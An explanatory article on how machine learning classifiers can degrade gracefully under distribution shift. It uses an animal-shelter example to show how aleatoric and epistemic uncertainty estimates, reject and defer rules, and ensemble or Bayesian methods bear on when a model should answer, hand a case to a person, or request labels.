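# Graceful degradation under distribution shift: the role of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates

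## What graceful degradation means and what the two kinds of uncertainty are

Graceful degradation is a system's ability to lose performance gradually, in ways its designers accepted beforehand, when conditions become worse than they planned for. The term comes from fault-tolerant computing, where the cause is usually a broken part. A machine learning model can degrade without any such fault when its inputs are unlike its training data. It degrades gracefully if it becomes less useful without becoming confidently wrong. Many proposals for achieving this rely on estimates of how uncertain the model's predictions are. Researchers commonly divide this uncertainty into a part that more training data could remove and a part that would remain.

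### From broken parts to unfamiliar inputs

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, formalized the idea for ordinary programs. Their method, the relaxation lattice, is an ordered family of specifications written in advance, each tied to a set of constraints. A program must meet its preferred specification as long as it can satisfy the strongest set. If a site crashes or the network splits, the program may fall back to a weaker set, which allows extra behaviour that Herlihy and Wing call "undesired but tolerated". For instance, a program that should serve the oldest item in a queue may serve the oldest unlocked item when another process holds the first one.

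Which behaviour to protect depends on what the system is for. In *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) separate critical functions from auxiliary ones. A car can still provide transport without its radio and air conditioning, but not without its brakes. Their elevator design for a ten-storey building has 124 components. Twelve are indispensable, including the door motor and the emergency brake, and 91 are optional. The other 21 track which floor the elevator has reached and can partly substitute for one another. If the dispatch software fails, the elevator stops at every floor, which is slow but still gets all passengers to their floors. A brittle system, by contrast, fails completely when it loses any single component.

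Shelton and Koopman's model assumes that a failed component stops sending output, so the rest of the system can detect the failure. It leaves out components that send invalid information in a valid format, which is how an image classifier fails. When the classifier is wrong, it still returns a label and a probability as usual. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and "stone wall" with 88%. Both were test images from ImageNet, the standard collection for this task, so confident errors don't require unfamiliar data.

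*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey of computer-vision methods, defines graceful degradation in machine learning as optimising the drop in a model's performance as it processes data further and further from its training distribution. Dymond cites Herlihy and Wing for the term's older sense. He is less concerned with the errors themselves than with how they occur, especially when the model is over-confident.

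An abrupt failure and a graceful one can have the same accuracy. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs of cats and dogs at an animal shelter might drop from 95% to 60% accuracy as evening falls. The failure is graceful if the classifier's stated confidence drops too, so that the staff check the murky photographs themselves. If it keeps reporting 95% confidence, the failure is abrupt, and the staff discover the errors only after a dog has been put with the cats.

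Accuracy can also drop suddenly. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), researchers trained small image networks and tested them under increasingly strong noise. The models that did best at one noise level lost more than 10% of their accuracy at the next, which was only slightly noisier. Models that did better under mild noise were often worse than the others under strong noise. These networks had about 370,000 parameters, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current models. Even so, a system tested only on data close to its training data may behave differently on data further from it.

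### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose the shelter's classifier was trained on a breeder's studio portraits. The shelter's pictures have different backgrounds and lighting, scruffier animals and perhaps a larger share of cats. This mixture includes two narrower kinds of shift that are useful to separate.

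In covariate shift, as Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems*, define it, the inputs change while their relation to the correct label stays the same. The same animals under a dim night lamp are an example: the photographs look different, but a cat is still a cat. In semantic shift, inputs appear that belong to none of the classes the model knows. Someone puts a rabbit on the table. The classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" have to add up to 1, so however it divides them, the answer is wrong. (There are other kinds. Balditsyn and colleagues also list label shift, where the proportions of the classes change but each class looks as it did before, as when the shelter fills up with kittens.)

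A distribution shift does not always harm a model. Correct labels often arrive late or never, so the people who run deployed models commonly monitor the inputs instead. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a change in the inputs does not show how it affects the model, and that the same change can come from the population or from a fault in the data pipeline. For example, a run of dark pictures at the shelter might come from black cats or from a dirty lens.

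### Two kinds of uncertainty

If a coin is known to be fair, the best possible forecast of the next toss is 50% heads, and watching another ten thousand tosses won't improve it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much training data one adds because the available input doesn't determine the outcome.

For a coin that nobody has seen before and that may be bent, the forecast is again 50%, because there is no reason to favor either side, but here observing tosses can improve it. If 700 of the first 1,000 land heads, the forecast moves to about 70%. The uncertainty that disappeared was epistemic. It came from what the forecaster had not yet learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The uncertainty that remains about each new toss, with its 70–30 odds, is aleatoric. Total uncertainty, the uncertainty of the final prediction, includes both kinds.

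Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a pair of coins like these to show that a single probability cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Averaging over all the biases the strange coin might have, with equal weight on each, gives a probability of one half, the same as for the fair coin. Their other example is the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty. To report the two uncertainties separately, a method has to keep more than the final probability.

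The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than in the coin example, because it depends on which inputs and models one allows. If a photograph is so blurred that it could show either a cat or a small dog, the uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that has only that photograph, but a second camera could resolve it. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which more patient records will not remove the noise of an unreliable clinical test, though switching to a better test may. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data.

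The choice of models matters in a similar way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw a set of points from two classes and one new point to classify. If only straight boundaries are allowed, every boundary that fits the data puts the new point in the same class, so its class seems certain. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some that fit the same data put it in the other class. The earlier certainty came from assuming that the boundary was straight, and it is unfounded if that assumption is false. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore count both uncertainty about whether the right model is among the candidates and uncertainty about which candidate it is as epistemic. More data of the same sort helps directly with the second. The first is very hard to measure, and in practice most methods assume that the right model is among the candidates.

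Distribution shift makes uncertainty even harder to assess, because the definitions assume a fixed setting (these inputs, these possible labels, this source of data) and a shift changes that setting. One can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses, but this becomes harder if somebody swaps the coin between tosses or a third outcome becomes possible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that such changes make assessing uncertainty difficult, if not impossible. Yet graceful degradation needs uncertainty estimates most under these conditions.

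Dymond uses the terms more loosely. He says epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data do not sufficiently represent the model's inputs, including when those inputs lie entirely outside the training distribution, and he likens aleatoric uncertainty to how well a model interpolates. His account of epistemic uncertainty fits common usage, but the comparison of aleatoric uncertainty to interpolation is doubtful. A model that interpolates badly for lack of examples would improve with more of them, so on the stricter definition its uncertainty is epistemic.

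### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it matches how often the model is wrong. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An underconfident tool would waste the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one would let unreliable predictions through unchecked. They also stress that calibration differs from accuracy. A tool that gave every patient the overall rate of the disease would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart.

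Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. Suppose the shelter's classifier assigns 80% confidence to 1,000 photographs, of which 750 are bright and 250 dim. It gets 90% of the bright ones right (675) and half of the dim ones (125), so 800 of the 1,000 are correct and its calibration is perfect. In winter, all the photographs are dim. The classifier still assigns 80% confidence but is right half the time, even though only the mix of bright and dim photographs has changed.

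Probabilities that were right for bright and dim pictures separately would have stayed right through the winter. That is a much stronger property than being right on average, and closer to what people want. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient cares about the reliability of the result in her own case. But we can check this property only for kinds of input that are in the data. For a kind that was absent, there are no counts to compare with the stated probabilities, and for the rabbit every stated confidence is too high.

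### Passive and active responses

When a system has some usable sign that an input is unfamiliar, it can respond in ways that Dymond groups into two families. His example is a drone that surveys a coastline after a tsunami and classifies what its camera sees as flooded areas, collapsed buildings or unaffected ground, so that the authorities know where to send help. Eventually the drone will fly over something its training images did not include.

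In a passive response, the model stays fixed and only its output changes. The drone can report that it is uncertain and recommend that a person catalogue the area by hand. Or it can give a coarser answer, such as saying that the land is flooded without naming the type of land under the water. Dymond also counts zero-shot classification as passive. In zero-shot classification, the drone uses a description its designers supplied in advance to identify a type of vehicle absent from its training images.

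An active response changes the model. The drone prompts its operator to label the strange object, and the label is used to update the model's parameters. If the whole environment has changed, occasional labels may not be enough, and the engineers may have to retrain the model for the new surroundings or prepare it beforehand to learn new tasks from a few examples.

Dymond's central claim is that uncertainty is the "most important factor in both passive and active approaches". He says the two differ in how they manage it, and concludes that accurate estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty will be important. Earlier in the survey, he calls epistemic uncertainty the most relevant kind for graceful degradation because it concerns unfamiliar data, so it isn't entirely clear how much he expects aleatoric estimates to contribute.

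Dymond argues this in a survey and did not test it by comparing how systems with good and bad uncertainty estimates degrade. Some of what he reports fits poorly with the claim. He says that research on zero-shot classification, domain adaptation (moving a model to a new environment) and learning from few examples concentrates on accuracy and mostly does not measure confidence. He may well be right that researchers should fill this gap, but it also means they were reporting progress on both sides of his division without checking whether the uncertainty estimates were any good. One adaptation method he describes trains a network on old and new data together to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and his account of it includes no uncertainty estimate.

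Even a perfect signal of how unfamiliar an input is would still be a single number, and it would not determine what the prediction should become. *TrustMix* (2026) starts from this limit and presents a way to move a fixed model's predictions towards a fallback as inputs get further from the training data. The user has to supply the fallback, much as Herlihy and Wing's programmer had to write the weaker specification before anything went wrong.

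## Why the right response depends on the kind of uncertainty

Somebody has to choose a system's fallback, and a sensible choice depends on what each possible response costs. An invented example shows how. Suppose the shelter replaces its classifier with an ensemble, a group of models that do the same task, and uses the average of their probabilities as its forecast. The ensemble consists of four networks. A wrong label costs the shelter 10, and handing a photograph to a member of staff costs 2 in working time. Four photographs arrive:

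- Photograph A shows an ordinary tabby. All four networks give "cat" 95%.
- Photograph B is of a familiar kind but badly blurred. All four give "cat" 50%.
- Photograph C shows a breed that was missing from the training data. Two networks give "cat" 95% and two give it 5%.
- Photograph D shows a hairless cat, another breed missing from the training data. All four give "dog" 99%.

The average forecast is 50% for both B and C, but for different reasons. For B, each network gives a probability of 50%, which points to aleatoric uncertainty. For C, each network is confident but the two pairs contradict each other, which points to epistemic uncertainty because the training data did not settle which pair is right. Researchers often measure this difference with entropies, but expected loss is enough here. We assume that the forecasts for A, B and C match how often similar photographs show cats, and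 that the forecast for D does not.

### An expert who is never wrong

If the system answers, it gives the likelier label, and the expected cost is 10 times the probability that this label is wrong. If a member of staff who never makes mistakes takes over, the cost is 2. Handing over is therefore cheaper whenever

10 × error probability > 2,

which means whenever the error probability exceeds 2/10. This is Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). With other prices, the threshold is the cost of a handover divided by the cost of an error. With two classes, the likelier label is wrong at most half the time, so a shelter whose handovers cost more than 5 would never use them.

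Under this rule the system answers A, with an expected loss of 0.5, and hands over B and C, with a loss of 2 each instead of 5. It has no reason to treat B and C differently, because the loss is the same whichever one the member of staff settles. The decision depends only on total uncertainty, so Dymond's conclusion that graceful degradation needs accurate estimates of both kinds is too strong for this passive response.

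Even the estimate of total uncertainty need not be very accurate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.2, it is enough to know that one class has a probability above 80%. The decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A system that assigns 99% confidence to its answers but is right 85% of the time is badly calibrated, yet answering is still the correct choice. If it is right only 70% of the time, it should hand over instead.

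### An expert who is sometimes wrong

Blurred photographs are hard for staff to label too. Suppose the staff member mislabels half of the photographs like B and 5% of the others. Handing over B then has an expected cost of 7 (2 for time and 5 for errors), compared with 5 for letting the system guess. Handing over C has an expected cost of 2.5 (2 for time and 0.5 for errors), half the cost of letting the system answer.

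| Photograph | Expected cost of answering | Handing over to a faultless expert | Handing over to a fallible expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.1 by the forecast, 10 in fact | 2 | 2.5 |

The response is still passive because the model is still fixed, but total uncertainty is no longer enough to choose it. A system given only the 50% forecast would have to treat B and C alike. Answering both would give a loss of 10, and handing over both would give a loss of 9.5. Answering B and handing over C gives a loss of 7.5.

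*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derived the general rule that, if handing over carries no penalty, the model should do so whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for handing over. The expert must then raise the probability of a correct answer by more than the ratio of that penalty to the penalty for an error, which is 2/10 in the shelter. For C the expert raises it from 50% to 95%, well above the threshold, and for B the expert does not raise it at all. The paper also showed that if the expert's error rate is the same on every input, the model's own confidence is enough to decide when to hand over, because the expert helps most where the model is least confident. Chow's rule covers the special case where that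 error rate is zero.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested something close to photograph B. They took CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of the classes. They let a small network pass pictures on to a larger one. A rule based on the small network's confidence wasted many handovers on the classes with random labels, where the larger network did equally badly. They also trained rules to predict the larger network's advantage from the small network's output, and these gave higher accuracy over a wide range of handover rates.

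These trained rules did not estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. They learned directly from labelled examples on which the researchers could compare the two networks. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore only one way to find out where an expert will help. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that ambiguous labels alone are a poor reason to hand a case to an expert, because the decision should depend on the expert's advantage over the model.

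The kind of uncertainty does not always determine the advantage. Mozannar and Sontag allow for experts who have information the model lacks. If the member of staff can walk to the kennel and look at the animal, the blur no longer matters, and handing over B incurs a loss of about 2.5. An estimate of the model's aleatoric uncertainty therefore predicts the expert's errors only when the expert works from the same input.

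A directly trained rule also has a weakness, because it needs examples of how the expert performs, and there are none for a breed that nobody at the shelter has photographed before. Jitkrittum and colleagues left out-of-distribution inputs to future work, and in one of their experiments even a very small trained rule fitted its training examples well but failed on new ones. For photograph C, disagreement among the networks may be the only available sign that a knowledgeable person would do better.

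Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) built a system on this division in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*. They compare a cheap model with an oracle that knows the true probabilities. The oracle's remaining loss is irreducible, and the rest of the cheap model's loss is reducible. In the shelter example, the fallible member of staff takes the role of the oracle. The expected loss on B is 5, all of it irreducible, while on C it is 0.5 irreducible and 4.5 reducible. Handing over is better than answering exactly when the reducible loss exceeds the handover penalty of 2.

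Their system can also decline to answer, for a fixed penalty. If the shelter's penalty for leaving a photograph unlabelled were 3, that would become the best response to B, compared with 5 for answering and 7 for handing it to the staff. C would still go to the staff, at a penalty of 2.5. Their method needs no retraining when these penalties change.

Its guarantee requires a demanding form of calibration. Of all the photographs on which the networks split as they do on C, half would need a true "cat" probability of 95% and the other half 5%. Checking this requires several independent labels for each photograph, and the photographs must be of the kinds the system receives in use. The benefit also varied in Peale and colleagues' experiments, and on some data simpler methods did about as well. They expect gains mainly where the two kinds of uncertainty are not too correlated. If nearly all the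 blurred photographs at the shelter also showed unfamiliar breeds, ranking by total uncertainty would give almost the same order as ranking by the reducible part.

Even perfectly separating the two kinds of uncertainty does not determine how to respond to each. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper on recognising facial expressions, argues that any single threshold on a single score rejects ambiguous faces and out-of-distribution inputs together. Its system uses two thresholds to send ambiguous but familiar faces to a person and reject unfamiliar inputs outright. The shelter instead sends the person the unfamiliar photograph and not the ambiguous one. Either policy can be right, depending on what the person can do with the input and how much harm a rejection would do.

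### Paying for labels

Suppose the shelter can also retrain the networks. A batch of labelled photographs of the new breed costs 30, and training on it would cut the ensemble's error on photographs like C from 50% to 5%. Each later photograph of that breed would then cost 0.5 to answer instead of 2.5 to hand over, so the shelter would recover the 30 after 15 such photographs. If it expects fewer than 15, it does better to keep handing them over.

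Labeling blurred photographs like B saves nothing, because the networks already give the correct probability of 50% and the expected cost of answering would still be 5 after any amount of training. A system that requested labels wherever total uncertainty was highest would give B and C equal priority, and might spend its money on labels for blurred photographs.

This decision needs a more precise estimate than Chow's rule, which depends only on which side of a threshold the error probability falls. Here the size of the improvement matters too. If the same labels cut the error only to 20%, answering would cost 2 and each later photograph would save 0.5, so the break-even point would move from 15 photographs to 60. The shelter also has to guess how often the breed will come in, which neither kind of uncertainty estimate provides.

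Experiments also show that the best uncertainty measure depends on the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared measures on several tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. When they used total uncertainty to decide which predictions to withhold, it worked best if they computed it with the same loss they used to judge the predictions. Measures of epistemic uncertainty worked best for choosing which examples to label.

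### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

The shelter's calculations are instances of a general account by Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start from a decision. Somebody must choose an action *a* without knowing the outcome *z*, and a loss function ℓ(*a*, *z*) gives the cost of each action under each outcome. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under the person's current beliefs. The uncertainty in those beliefs is this lowest expected loss:

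uncertainty = min over *a* of E[ℓ(*a*, *z*)].

Some familiar measures of uncertainty follow from particular choices of loss. If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the uncertainty is Shannon entropy. Two people with identical beliefs may therefore need different measures if they face different decisions.

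New data change the beliefs, and perhaps the best action with them. The expected reduction is

uncertainty now − E[uncertainty after the new data],

where the expectation runs over all the data that might arrive. If one lets the amount of new data grow without limit, this difference is the reducible part of the uncertainty and whatever is left is irreducible. For C, with the fallible member of staff available, the best action now is to hand over, at 2.5. After the labels it is to answer, at 0.5. The reduction of 2 is the saving per photograph that the shelter set against the price of the labels. For B the figure is 5 both before and after. Statisticians have long used such calculations: under exact Bayesian updating, the usual estimate of the reduction equals what they call the expected value of sample information.

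The reducible part depends on which actions are possible. Suppose two networks give "cat" 55% and the other two give it 99%, for an average of 77%. If the system must pick a label, it picks "cat" at an expected cost of 2.3. Learning which pair is right would not change that choice, so the reducible part is zero even though the networks disagree. Hofman and colleagues describe this limitation of measuring epistemic uncertainty by counting only wrong labels. Now suppose the system can also hand the case to a faultless expert at a cost of 2, which becomes the best action. If the shelter learned that the confident pair was right, it could answer at an expected cost of 0.1. If it learned that the other pair was right, it would still hand over at 2. With each pair equally likely to be right, the expected cost falls from 2 to 1.05, so 0.95 is now reducible.

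It also depends on how the model learns and which data are collected. More studio portraits of familiar breeds might not reduce the uncertainty about C. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs an extreme case with two regions of input. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss. In the second, one hidden fact fixes every label. If all the training data come from the first region, more data from there reveal nothing about the second, but a single label from the second reveals all the others there. The standard measure counts the uncertainty about the second region as entirely epistemic, but the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that more training data would remove, excludes it.

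Young also considers a milder case where a small share of the training data comes from the second region. The number of examples needed is then inversely proportional to that share. If one photograph in a thousand shows the new breed, a shelter that labels photographs as they arrive can expect to learn almost nothing about it from the first hundred, while a shelter that looks for photographs of the breed starts learning immediately.

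Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty, instead of computing the full division into aleatoric and epistemic parts. This still requires predicting the new labels, and the prediction normally has to come from the model itself.

### The case for using only the total

Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument, popular with Bayesians, that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that is forced to decide. This is correct for the shelter if the system must label every photograph, because B and C then both incur a loss of 5, and knowing why the forecast is 50% does not help the system choose a label.

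Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that a system often does not have to decide. It may be able to refuse, as with Chow's reject option, or act to reduce its uncertainty. Their point about reducing uncertainty is sound, but the reject option is a weaker example, because a system that follows Chow's rule needs to know only its total uncertainty. The source of the uncertainty begins to matter for refusal when the value of refusing varies from one input to the next, as it does when the staff cannot read blurred photographs either.

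The forecast of 50% alone is not enough to work out that the shelter should answer B and hand over C. A complete probability model would contain much more than the total uncertainty of a prediction. It would include how likely the member of staff is to be right about each photograph and what new labels would probably show, and one could calculate every cost in the example from it. A Bayesian could therefore accept all this and still see no need for two separate uncertainties. Bickford Smith and colleagues take a position close to this, since they want their decision-theoretic account to replace the aleatoric–epistemic view.

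### When all four networks are confidently wrong

The ensemble predicts a loss of 0.1 for answering D. The actual loss is 10, whereas handing the photograph to the fallible member of staff would have given a loss of 2.5. Because the four networks agree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. The estimated total uncertainty is also low, so neither estimate reveals the problem.

The mistake also prevents the active response, which is to request labels. Suppose hairless cats keep arriving, the networks keep classifying them as dogs, and labels costing 30 would again cut the error to 5%. Each later photograph would cost 0.5 instead of 10, so the total saving would exceed the cost of the labels by the fourth photograph. But the possible saving calculated from the ensemble's figures is zero, so a system that relies on them never requests the labels.

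Errors in the estimates do not always do this much damage. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong handover decision is exactly the gap between the two options, so mistakes about borderline cases do little harm. Adjusting the thresholds can also help with some errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and reports that a separate threshold for each class gives better results on remote-sensing images. This would help little with D, because the networks are more confident about it than about the tabby. A threshold strict enough to catch D would also hand over ordinary dogs that the networks label correctly with 95% confidence.

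Better calculations on the ensemble's outputs would not expose the error either. Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the "best" action is best only under the model's beliefs, which may be wrong, and that one has to check a model against outside evidence before trusting it. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), one can compute the aleatoric and epistemic terms from the model without labels, but generally only an oracle could compute the term that ties the model to the outside world. To discover that hairless cats are a problem, the shelter needs correct labels for some photographs that its networks seem certain about.

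## How to estimate the two uncertainties

The shelter's networks give similar forecasts for photograph B and conflicting ones for photograph C, although the average is 50% for both. To act on that difference automatically, a system needs a number for each kind of uncertainty. It also needs a source of alternative predictions, because an ordinary network gives only one. Most methods use the same few formulas and differ mainly in how they produce the alternatives.

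### Splitting entropy

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. If the probability of "cat" is *p*, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For an ensemble of classifiers, the split works like this:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the average prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of the members' own entropies
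- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived this split for Bayesian neural networks, and it is still the most common choice in classification. For C, the average forecast is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's own forecast is either 95% or 5%, which has an entropy of 0.286 bits. The remaining 0.714 bits are epistemic.

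| Photograph | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tabby) | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| B (blurred) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (new breed, networks split) | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| D (hairless cat, networks agree on "dog") | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

The epistemic term is never negative, and it is zero only when all the members give the same probabilities. In information theory it is called mutual information, and it measures how many bits the true label is expected to reveal about which network is right. Depeweg and colleagues show that, in a Bayesian network, it equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights once the label is known.

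Mutual information is closer to a measure of disagreement than of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several faults that Wimmer and colleagues found in 2023, including that the measure does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible bias of the strange coin knows nothing about it, yet the formula assigns only 0.279 bits to epistemic uncertainty and 0.721 to aleatoric. Photograph C scores much higher because its networks confidently predict opposite labels. The score reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when half the networks give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1.

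The same paper's preferred method treats each class separately and uses the variance of the members' probabilities as the epistemic part. For "cat" in C, that variance is 0.2025 out of a total of 0.25. The paper reports that this method avoids the faults, but it seems to do little better on the coin, where it assigns 0.083 out of 0.25, about a third, to epistemic uncertainty, compared with 28% under the entropy split.

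### Splitting variance

When the prediction is a number, variance is easier to work with. Suppose two networks estimate a dog's weight from its photograph. One predicts 10 kg and the other 14 kg, and each gives its prediction a variance of 4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 kg. Depeweg and colleagues apply the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the variances + variance of the means.

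The average of the variances is 4, which is the aleatoric part. The means lie 2 kg on either side of 12, so their variance is also 4, which is the epistemic part. The total variance is 8. Taking square roots converts these to kilograms (2, 2 and about 2.8), but the first two no longer sum to the third.

The two splits can disagree about which input is more uncertain. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that they match loosely when each network's prediction is close to a bell curve and the networks report similar variances. Mutual information then depends on the ratio of the epistemic variance to the aleatoric one, and cannot exceed

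½ log₂(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance),

which is half a bit for this dog. If each network had given a variance of 400 instead of 4, the epistemic variance would still be 4, but the limit on the mutual information would fall to 0.007 bits. The networks are still 4 kg apart, but one noisy weighing would hardly help to decide between them. If the shelter cares about errors in kilograms, variance is the better guide. If it wants to know what the next label would teach, mutual information is.

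*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that variance also ignores the shape of a prediction. For example, one network might give the dog equal chances of weighing 10 or 14 kg, while another gives it a 75% chance of 12 kg and a 12.5% chance each of 8 and 16. Both predictions have a mean of 12 and a variance of 4, so the epistemic variance is zero. Yet the networks have no possible weight in common, and weighing the dog once would show which was right. The mutual information here is one bit. But mutual information is harder to compute for continuous quantities. Depeweg and colleagues had to estimate it from samples, and they warn that this becomes difficult when the output has many dimensions.

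### Ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks

The most direct way to get alternative predictions is to train several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks with the same design and training data, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. The training loss has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers is one. A network that predicts numbers outputs both a mean and a variance. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities or, for numbers, a combination of their means and variances, as in the example of the dog's weight.

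Training and running five networks takes five times the computation of one, though they can run in parallel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees. This made the results worse, perhaps because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They also tested a popular shortcut in which each network outputs only a number, and the spread of those numbers is used as the uncertainty. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, this did worse than having the networks learn the variance too. The shortcut includes the epistemic part of the variance but leaves out the aleatoric part, which is the noise.

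This method relies on different random starts to make the networks disagree where the data don't determine the answer. It doesn't reward disagreement, and for photograph D, four random starts led to the same wrong answer.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training starts from an assumed distribution, the prior, and updates it using the data. To make a prediction, one draws a set of weights from the updated distribution, runs the network, repeats this many times and applies the same formulas to the outputs. Calculating the updated distribution exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so every practical version approximates it.

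Depeweg and colleagues gave each network weight its own mean and variance, and fed the network a random extra input to represent noise. The variation in predictions from redrawing the weights is epistemic, and the variation from redrawing the extra input is aleatoric. They tested this on 750 points from an artificial curve whose noise changed along its length. The epistemic estimate rose where data were scarce, and total uncertainty did not identify those regions. But the split depended on how they approximated the weight distribution, so a poor approximation can spoil it even when the formula is right. One setting gave results close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method they treat as the gold standard, while others, including the widely used variational Bayes, did not.

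Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced, takes much less work to set up because there is only one network to train. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, each pass gives a slightly different prediction, and the passes can serve as ensemble members. Each final prediction then takes dozens of passes, and *HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) used 30 to 50. The method assumes that switching off units at random imitates real uncertainty about the weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this when nobody has tuned the dropout rate on the training data, because any sensible distribution over the weights has to depend on those data. They find it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

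The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a trained network. This avoids retraining, but it covers only weights near one solution, whereas the members of an ensemble may have reached quite different solutions.

### Both estimates from a single pass

Many passes are hard to run on a drone or a phone. Some designs therefore base epistemic uncertainty on how far an input lies from the training data, instead of on disagreement between predictions. Liu and colleagues proposed one such design in 2020, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). An ordinary network can give very different pictures almost the same internal representation, so that a hairless cat ends up among the dogs. SNGP constrains the layers to roughly preserve distances between inputs. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance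 from the training examples. This method needs only one network and one pass. It assumes that distance inside the network reflects the differences that matter for the label, which is not guaranteed. For example, a dim photograph of an ordinary tabby could lie further from the training data than a well-lit hairless cat.

Evidential networks directly output a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet, whose parameters can be read as imaginary counts of each class. With two classes, counts of (1, 1) give every bias equal weight, as for the strange coin, while counts of (50, 50) put nearly all the weight close to one half. Both give a forecast of 50%, but the entropy split gives 0.279 bits of epistemic uncertainty for (1, 1) and 0.007 bits for (50, 50).

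In evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, the network learns to output such counts from ordinary labelled examples. This assumes that one label per picture is enough to teach it how large the counts should be. Density-based designs such as PostNet instead estimate how common an input's internal representation was among the training examples of each class, and assign larger counts where it was common. They rely on that estimate being accurate even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Both kinds need little computation at prediction time. However, in the ImageNet benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), they did worse than an ordinary single network at selecting which predictions to withhold.

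### Sets of distributions

A credal set is a set of probability distributions with no weights on them. It is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. With two classes it is an interval, and an ensemble's lowest and highest forecasts can serve as the endpoints. The interval for "cat" is then 50% to 50% for photograph B and 5% to 95% for photograph C. The width represents epistemic uncertainty. More elaborate versions train several Bayesian networks from different priors.

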